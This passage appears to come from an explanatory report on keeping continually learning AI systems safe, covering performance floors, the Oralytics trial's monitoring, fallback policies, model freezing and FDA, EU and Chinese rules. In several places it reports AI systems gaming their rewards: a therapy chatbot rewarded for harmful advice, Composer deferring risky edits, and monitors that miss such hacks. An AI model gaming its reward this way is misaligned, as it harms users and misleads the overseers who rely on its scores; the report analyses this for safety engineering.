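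A company could have another language model label each reply as harmful or harmless, and block those labelled harmful. But a proof would then cover only the labels, not the harm itself, and the learner could drift towards harmful replies that are labelled harmless. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained drifted in a similar way after they filtered its training data.

Hard limits work better on what an agent can do with its tools. A permission system can stop a coding agent from changing files outside a project folder, whatever the agent writes, but it can't stop the agent from adding a subtle bug to a file inside that folder.

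### Performance floors

Some methods guarantee a minimum level of performance while the system learns. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their rule is

Σ μ(aₛ) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every round t

where the sum covers rounds 1 to t, μ(aₛ) is the average reward of the action taken in round s, μ₀ is the average reward of a familiar baseline, and α is the share the company is willing to lose.

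In the message app, the baseline could be message A, which works half the time and so earns an average of 0.5 per round. If the learner must always have at least 95% of the baseline's total reward, it needs at least 475 after 1,000 rounds, so it can fall at most 25 behind the baseline while exploring. It can't fall that far behind at the start, because the 95% requirement applies at every round and allows a gap of only 2.5 after 100 rounds.

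Each round of message A earns 0.025 more than the floor requires. The learner has no data on message B, so it has to allow for B never working, in which case trying it once would use up 0.475 of the accumulated surplus. It therefore has to send A 19 times before it can try B.

In every round, the algorithm picks the most promising message and calculates how far above the floor it would be if every uncertain estimate were at the low end of its confidence interval. If the result is negative, it sends A instead. As B's record improves, the low end of its interval rises, and once it passes 0.475 the algorithm can send B freely. This would typically take about 3,500 tries with the paper's simplest intervals and a 5% risk of error. The paper also gives tighter intervals for practical use.

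Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extended the idea in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* to decisions that depend on the situation, such as which advert to show each person. They proved that the total reward lost to this caution stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Their guarantee, like the main one in *Conservative Bandits*, holds with high probability and covers average rewards, so an unlucky run can still earn less than the floor. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) covers the rewards actually received, but assumes that the baseline always gives a known, constant reward.

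A floor on the total can also react very slowly. After 10,000 rounds of message B, the learner's total would be about 1,250 above the floor. If an update then broke the app completely, the app could fail about 2,600 times in a row before the total dropped below the floor. A floor on recent rewards would react sooner but allow less exploration.

Floors are harder to guarantee when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that exploration can lead to situations from which even the baseline recovers poorly. If people delete the app because it sent them too many messages, going back to message A won't earn anything from them. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), which proves a different kind of floor, warns that engineers need to check a method's assumptions before relying on its guarantee in a new setting.

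### What the Oralytics team caught

Oralytics combined limits with fallbacks and monitoring. Its limits on the probability of sending a prompt protected participants and helped give analysts enough cases with and without a prompt to compare.

The 70-day schedule on each participant's phone used less of the participant's data the longer it went without an update. For the first day, the algorithm used the participant's current data. For the rest of the first two weeks, it used the latest brushing score and assumed that the participant hadn't opened the app. After that, every decision was a 50-50 random choice, as in the fallback for software failures. The system also kept late or malformed data out of its policy updates.

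The software looked for unusual numbers of prompts, and staff checked a dashboard daily. Trella and colleagues sorted possible problems into three levels of severity. Red problems could harm participants' experience or ruin the trial's data. Yellow problems interfered with learning or personalization but were less urgent because prompts would continue under the fallbacks. Both triggered an immediate email to the engineers. Green problems had to be recorded so that analysts could account for them later.

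By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red incidents. In a yellow incident, it couldn't determine a participant's current situation because data from the app was missing. As more people joined the trial, the software had exceeded another component's limit on requests per minute, and that component began returning empty replies. The automatic check caught the failure, and the engineers set up a more efficient way to request the data.

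Staff found a green incident when the dashboard showed that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm's service was working, but the main controller, the program that passed schedules to the phones, hadn't waited long enough for the service's reply and had sent blank schedules to some participants. Engineers fixed the controller the next business day and recorded which people and decisions the fault had affected.

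The fallback didn't help because it was part of the service that was still working. The green label also seems too mild for an incident that left some participants with no prompts scheduled. In both incidents, programs failed to communicate with each other, which these monitors were good at detecting. The same checks would have missed the problem if the algorithm had learned to send a normal number of useless prompts.

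### Switching to a simpler policy

Oralytics fell back on coin flips when its software failed. A system can also switch to a simpler policy when the software works but the learned policy looks unreliable. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tested this on video streaming, where a program chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of video. The learned policy, Pensieve, did better than a simple rule on the kind of network it had trained on. On other networks it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing at random.

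The researchers tried three warning signals:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A detector compared recent network speeds with those in the training data.
- **Disagreement about value.** Five networks predicted how well the policy would do from the current situation, and the system measured how far their predictions differed.
- **Disagreement about actions.** The system compared the choices of five policies that had trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

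They set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar networks, then tested them on 30 mismatched pairs of training and test data. Each version improved on plain Pensieve's average and worst results. The version that detected unfamiliar inputs had the best average and worst-case results, while the one that measured disagreement about value had the highest single score. The version that measured disagreement about actions did much worse, with an average below random choices. The researchers suspect that the five policies had learned different but equally good strategies. If so, the policies would disagree even on familiar networks, and the threshold would have to be too high to catch real problems.

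On familiar networks, all three versions of the switch did worse than Pensieve alone. A later method, presented in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), uses uncertainty to block individual actions instead of switching to another policy. It consistently reduced safety violations under unfamiliar conditions, though only in simulation.

Pensieve didn't learn during these tests, and an online learner would complicate the method. The learner's training data keeps growing, so engineers would have to keep updating the detector, and it could come to classify gradual changes in users' behaviour as normal. The learner would also get no on-policy data from the unfamiliar situations in which the simpler policy took over.

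These signals may also miss reward hacking. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained repeatedly talked with the gameable users, who rewarded its harmful advice. A detector for unfamiliar inputs could have found nothing unusual, and several value networks might all have predicted a high reward for the advice.

### How much harm comes before the alarm

Monitors detect only what they measure. Because Cursor tracked Composer's rate of editing, it noticed that the model was putting off risky edits. A company that monitors only the reward is likely to miss reward hacking, since the hack makes the reward go up.

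Even a monitor that measures the right thing may need time to collect enough cases. Suppose an update causes harm in one session in 1,000, one in 20 affected users reports it, and the company investigates after five reports. On average, the system will have harmed 100 people over 100,000 sessions by then. At 10,000 sessions a day, this takes ten days, and a system that updates every five hours will produce 48 more checkpoints in that time. Investigating after the first report would cut the average delay to two days, but staff would spend more time on false alarms.

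The calculation applies only if users notice the harm immediately. If the harm takes another two weeks to appear, there will have been about 67 more updates by then, and engineers will have to work out which update caused it. The learner may also have received good rewards for the harmful behaviour in the meantime, as when a programmer accepts an edit with a hidden bug. Cursor could restore an older checkpoint, but that would not remove the bug from the programmer's code.

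## Would freezing the model be safer, and what do regulators allow?

Freezing the live model is the simplest way to prevent dozens of new checkpoints from appearing before anyone notices a problem. A frozen model can still cause harm that takes two weeks to appear, but engineers will at least know which version caused it.

### The case for freezing

If evaluators spend three weeks testing a frozen model, their report will still describe the version people are using, and its list of faults will still be useful. If a hospital learns that a scan-reading program makes mistakes on images from one type of scanner, staff can read those images themselves. A program that kept learning might correct this fault and develop another that nobody has listed.

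Ordinary use also adds to the evidence about a frozen model. Suppose a service handles 10,000 interactions a day. After 30 days without a serious failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 100,000, if staff would have noticed a failure and users' requests haven't changed. If the operator updates the model every five hours, each checkpoint handles only about 2,100 interactions, which supports a bound of about 1 in 700. The whole month is still evidence about the learning process, but the next checkpoint could differ from all the earlier ones.

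A frozen model is also simpler to approve. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a review of 30 years of medical AI, raises the concern that a continuously learning algorithm could diverge from the version the regulator reviewed.

A realistic case for freezing a model is that testers can take as long as they need, and no update will make their results out of date. Behdin and colleagues, who oppose freezing, summarize the case for it as the claim that developers can test a fixed policy exhaustively. That claim is too strong for a language model, which can receive far more different requests than anyone could test.

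### Four ways the world changes

Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safer, because the world around it changes. They accept some exceptions, such as checkers. Researchers have solved the game, so a program that plays it perfectly has nothing left to learn.

Their argument applies to what they call "measurable deployment". In this setting, the task is too complex for the system to master with the resources it has, and a trustworthy reward is still available after release. They identify four sources of change:

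- **The system's own actions.** A recommender changes what its users like, and every match that Lyft's system makes moves a driver to a different part of the city.
- **The surroundings.** Seasons change, markets shift and hardware ages.
- **The goals.** A new law or a change in a company's priorities can mean that behaviour that used to deserve a high reward no longer does.
- **New situations.** Some of the code that Tab's users write is unlike anything in its training data.

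Learning from rewards handles some of these changes better than others. If a new law bans something, the reward stays the same until an engineer rewrites it, and someone must then check what the system learns from the new reward. A system can learn from a new kind of accident only after one has happened. If the change comes from the system's own actions, further learning may make the change worse, as in the video app where each round of retraining could increase viewing. The argument for continued learning is strongest for gradual changes from outside, as in Behdin and colleagues' example of an industrial robot arm that repeats one task and slowly loses accuracy as its joints wear.

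### The Rusting Pendulum

They tested this kind of change in Rusting Pendulum, the simulation mentioned earlier of a pendulum with a rusting joint. A motor has to swing a hanging rod upright and keep it there. The learner observes the rod's position and speed and chooses one of seven levels of torque (turning force). The reward at each step is

r = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001A²)

where θ is the rod's angle from upright, ω is its speed of rotation and A is the torque. The highest possible reward is zero, for a rod that stands upright and still without any torque.

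Rust adds a resistance of −bω to the rod's motion. The coefficient b grows roughly with the square of time, with some random noise. For a rod of mass m and length l, the torque needed to cancel this resistance is

A = bml²ω/3

For example, a rod that weighs 1 kilogram, is 1 metre long and turns at 3 radians a second needs 0.1 newton-metres of extra torque when b is 0.1, and 0.5 when b is 0.5. A policy trained on a clean hinge will therefore apply too little torque to a rusty one.

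One version of the policy kept learning throughout a single episode of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a checkpoint and ran it without further updates. They repeated the experiment 30 times. Without rust, the later checkpoints did as well as the learner, because the best policy never changed. With rust, the frozen checkpoints got worse while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. Behdin and colleagues show the gap as curves but don't quantify it, and they note that tuning the learning rate might narrow it.

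The experiment is good evidence that a frozen policy can perform worse when its surroundings change, but weaker evidence about what a company should do with a product. The simulator calculates the reward exactly, so no user can give misleading feedback, and nobody gets hurt when the rod falls. The researchers also saved checkpoints at only one interval, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would close with more frequent replacements.

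An engineer who expected rust could also have trained the policy at many levels of friction before release. Behdin and colleagues answer that this helps, but only within the range of conditions covered in training.

### Retraining with a check

A company can also deal with decay by retraining the model from time to time, testing the new version, and keeping it frozen until the next release. Behdin and colleagues accept this as a legitimate learning rule. They draw its performance as a sawtooth that falls while the model is frozen and jumps after each retraining, but stays below the line for a model that learns continuously. The drawing illustrates their argument and isn't based on data. It also leaves out the possibility that the continuous learner could get worse, as Dohare and colleagues' walking robot did when it lost the ability to learn.

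They object to retraining mainly because people usually decide when and how to do it, which limits the system to what people know. They think this matters most where people know little, as in exploring other planets, or where performance has no upper limit, as in stock trading.

A company can automate the decision to retrain without automating the decision to release. Software can detect that performance is falling, collect new data and train a candidate, which is then tested before release. This delays updates somewhat. For most products, the disagreement is therefore about how long to hold back a new version and whether a person should be able to block its release.

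Whether freezing the model would be safer depends partly on how far the company can trust the reward. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to rewards that can be trusted, and discuss cases where that trust is hard to establish. A robot vacuum cleaner in a factory is surrounded by instruments that measure its work, but in a home it gets only occasional feedback. A worn sensor can also send misleading data that spoils the learning.

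However, they count click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback. A company can record these accurately, but they may be poor measures of what it wants. The thumbs-up ratings behind OpenAI's GPT-4o update were presumably recorded accurately too. That update also went through tests before release, so slower updates don't fix a bad reward, although they give people a chance to notice it.

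In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of check on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their system repeatedly retrained the model on a growing set of patient records and tested each retrained version on the same 4,067 patients. The original model had a sensitivity of 72.3%. In one cycle, records from another hospital entered the training data and sensitivity fell to 70.2%. This was above the system's fixed minimum, but the drop from the original was larger than the system allowed, so it referred that version to clinicians.

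In another cycle, the researchers corrupted the new data, and sensitivity fell to 42.8%. The system rejected the candidate and also raised an alarm about the version already in use, which was failing on the same data. The hospital would then need a fallback, because rejecting the update would leave it with a model that no longer worked.

The researchers created these problems to trigger particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as intended but not that they would catch an unexpected fault. A separate test used real differences between two hospitals. The system reliably detected the change in batches of at least 500 patients and raised no false alarms at the chosen threshold. But it monitors only whether the patients' data looks different, so it could miss a change in what the same symptoms mean.

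### How long should a version stay in use?

A hospital unit that admits 25 patients a day needs 20 days to collect data from a batch of 500. Developers of products with more users can choose a much shorter interval between updates, but they have to weigh having more time for testing against using newer data.

Suppose a company has 120,000 fresh test cases a year and divides them equally among its releases. Suppose also that the model's success rate falls by 0.05 percentage points for each day after its training data ends. If the company reviews each version for r days and then uses it for T days, the average age of the newest training data during use is r + T/2 days. The bound in the table is the highest failure rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test that finds no failures.

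| Time between releases | Review time | Test cases per release | Bound on failure rate | Average age of newest data | Average loss in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | under 1 hour | 68 | 4.3% | about 3 hours | under 0.01 points |
| 1 week | 1 day | 2,300 | 0.13% | 4.5 days | 0.2 points |
| 1 month | 1 week | 10,000 | 0.03% | 22 days | 1.1 points |
| 3 months | 3 weeks | 30,000 | 0.01% | 67 days | 3.3 points |

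Under these assumptions, moving from five-hour to weekly releases is well worthwhile, because it lowers performance by only about 0.2 points and makes the bound more than 30 times tighter. Moving from monthly to quarterly releases lowers performance by another 2.2 points and makes the bound only three times tighter. That might be worthwhile for a medical device but probably not for a code editor.

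The loss from freezing a model depends heavily on how fast it decays. If the model lost 0.5 points a day, the average loss would be 2.3 points with weekly releases and 11 with monthly ones. A company can measure the rate of decay by keeping a small group of users on an old version.

Longer intervals have other drawbacks. Each new version differs more from the last one, so logs from the old version are less useful for evaluating it. The company can't leave urgent faults unfixed for three months, so it needs a faster route for repairs, and changes that take this route get the least scrutiny. A longer interval also slows a feedback loop without removing it. If each retraining increases viewing in the video app, quarterly retraining will still increase it.

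A company can update a model at different intervals in different settings. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, a report on monitoring heart safety in clinical trials, suggests that a device could learn in a low-risk setting when there isn't yet enough data to train it well. Once it performs acceptably, developers would freeze it until the next planned version.

### Approving changes in advance

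In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve some changes in advance as part of a "predetermined change control plan".

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the agency expects for AI. The guidance isn't legally binding, although the law behind it is. The August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts for a plan.

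The first part describes the planned changes. For a tool that detects blocked blood vessels in brain scans, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on new scans to raise its sensitivity, or to make it work with another brand of scanner. The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan couldn't turn a tool for detecting strokes into one for detecting tumours.

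A modification protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer must choose the pass marks in advance and include them in the protocol. The test data has to be separate from the training data, and the protocol should explain how newer data will replace or add to older data as patients and treatments change. If a retrained model fails a test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and not release that change.

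The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the latest version. This guards against bio-creep, the slow decline that Feng and colleagues studied. Similarly, a competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

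The remaining part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. Assessing them together matters because changes can interact, as they seem to have in the GPT-4o update.

A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new authorization, and departing from the plan can make it illegal to sell the device. The FDA can respond by seizing devices or seeking a court order.

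### Can a medical device update itself?

The 2024 guidance explicitly covers devices whose software installs changes automatically, a process the FDA also calls "continuous learning". The agency says it will consider plans for these devices, but that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can change, and that they specify how often updates will happen and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient.

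If the maker of an app like Oralytics applied for such a plan, it could easily set boundaries, such as limits on the probability of sending a prompt. Setting pass marks would be harder. A manufacturer can test a new scan-reading model on scans that doctors have already labelled, but nobody knows how people will respond to a new policy for sending prompts until they receive the prompts. The app's maker would have to estimate the effect from randomized logs or try the policy on a few users first.

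The FDA also wants a device's labelling to reflect the version in use, including its current performance and the data behind each change. Keeping that labelling current would be impractical for a model updated as often as Tab.

Afdideh and colleagues report that the FDA had authorized over 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and they describe devices on the market as generally locked. One FDA category, for software that processes radiology images, excludes adaptive algorithms. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a change control plan. She doesn't say whether any of these plans allow automatic updates. FDA policy leaves room for a device that learns continuously, but these figures don't show that one is on the market.

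*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under one of these plans to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA had authorized the plan with the original device. The developers retrained the model and, before release, tested a locked version on patients whose data they hadn't used in training. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse than it in subgroups of patients.

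Locked devices need monitoring too. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse event reports involving AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The study found the FDA's reporting system inadequate for judging the safety of these devices. Manufacturers report events such as injuries, but a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event, so a device could get steadily worse for years without appearing in the database. This supports Behdin and colleagues' concern about freezing.

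### Europe and China

In the European Union, an AI medical device must comply with both the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), a change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the system's technical documentation.

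This resembles an FDA plan but comes with less detail about how to use it. Afdideh and colleagues write that it is still unclear what counts as a substantial modification, and that no EU law or guidance yet creates an equivalent of the FDA's procedure. A developer could describe a planned change and still be unsure whether a later update fell within the description.

Article 15(4) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also addresses feedback loops. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, but it doesn't set a numerical limit or specify a test. The article would clearly be relevant to the model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, because a hospital that acted on those ratings would change the records used for the next update. It is less clear whether the article would cover Composer's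 habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits, since that came from a gap in the reward. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, so developers don't yet have to comply with either article.

China's medical regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, is stricter and doesn't allow a device to learn while it is in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The algorithm must be locked, so that identical inputs always produce the same result. A developer can still retrain it and release an update. The regulator normally treats any change to the algorithm itself as major, so the developer must submit it for review. If only the training data has changed, the update is major when performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the registered version. Otherwise the developer can handle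 it internally.

The test for significance depends on the number of test cases as well as the size of the change. If a developer tests each version on a separate set of 200 cases, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% usually won't be significant. With 20,000 cases each, a fall of one percentage point will be. Unless the regulator also sets a minimum number of test cases, a developer who tests on fewer cases is more likely to avoid a review.

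### Approving a version, a range or a process

China's regulator approves a particular version of a device. The FDA's plans and Article 43(4) let developers get approval for a version together with a range of later changes. An FDA plan also specifies how the manufacturer will train and test each new version, and every version must still pass those tests.

Approving only the learning process would better suit a system that learns quickly, because one approval could cover any number of checkpoints. But a learning rule can run exactly as approved and still produce a bad policy, which is also the weakness of the Oralytics team's registration of its algorithm.

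Gilbert and colleagues argue in their 2022 white paper that regulators should pay more attention to how designers specify a task, because they think the main risks of reinforcement learning arise there. They would like designers of safety-critical systems to become more like civil engineers, with credentials that public authorities can certify. This would make someone responsible for the reward before learning starts. But designers have much less experience of how people respond to a learning system than civil engineers have with bridges.

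Medical rules don't apply to products such as Tab and Composer. For the most capable general-purpose models, some researchers have proposed safety cases, which come from industries where failures can be deadly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, so a developer would have to explain why both the training run and the finished model were safe enough.

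An online learner trains while it is deployed, so the company would have to make both arguments before starting the loop. It would also have to specify which results would make it stop the loop. If it instead wrote a new safety case for every update and waited for a review each time, it would be releasing frozen models again.
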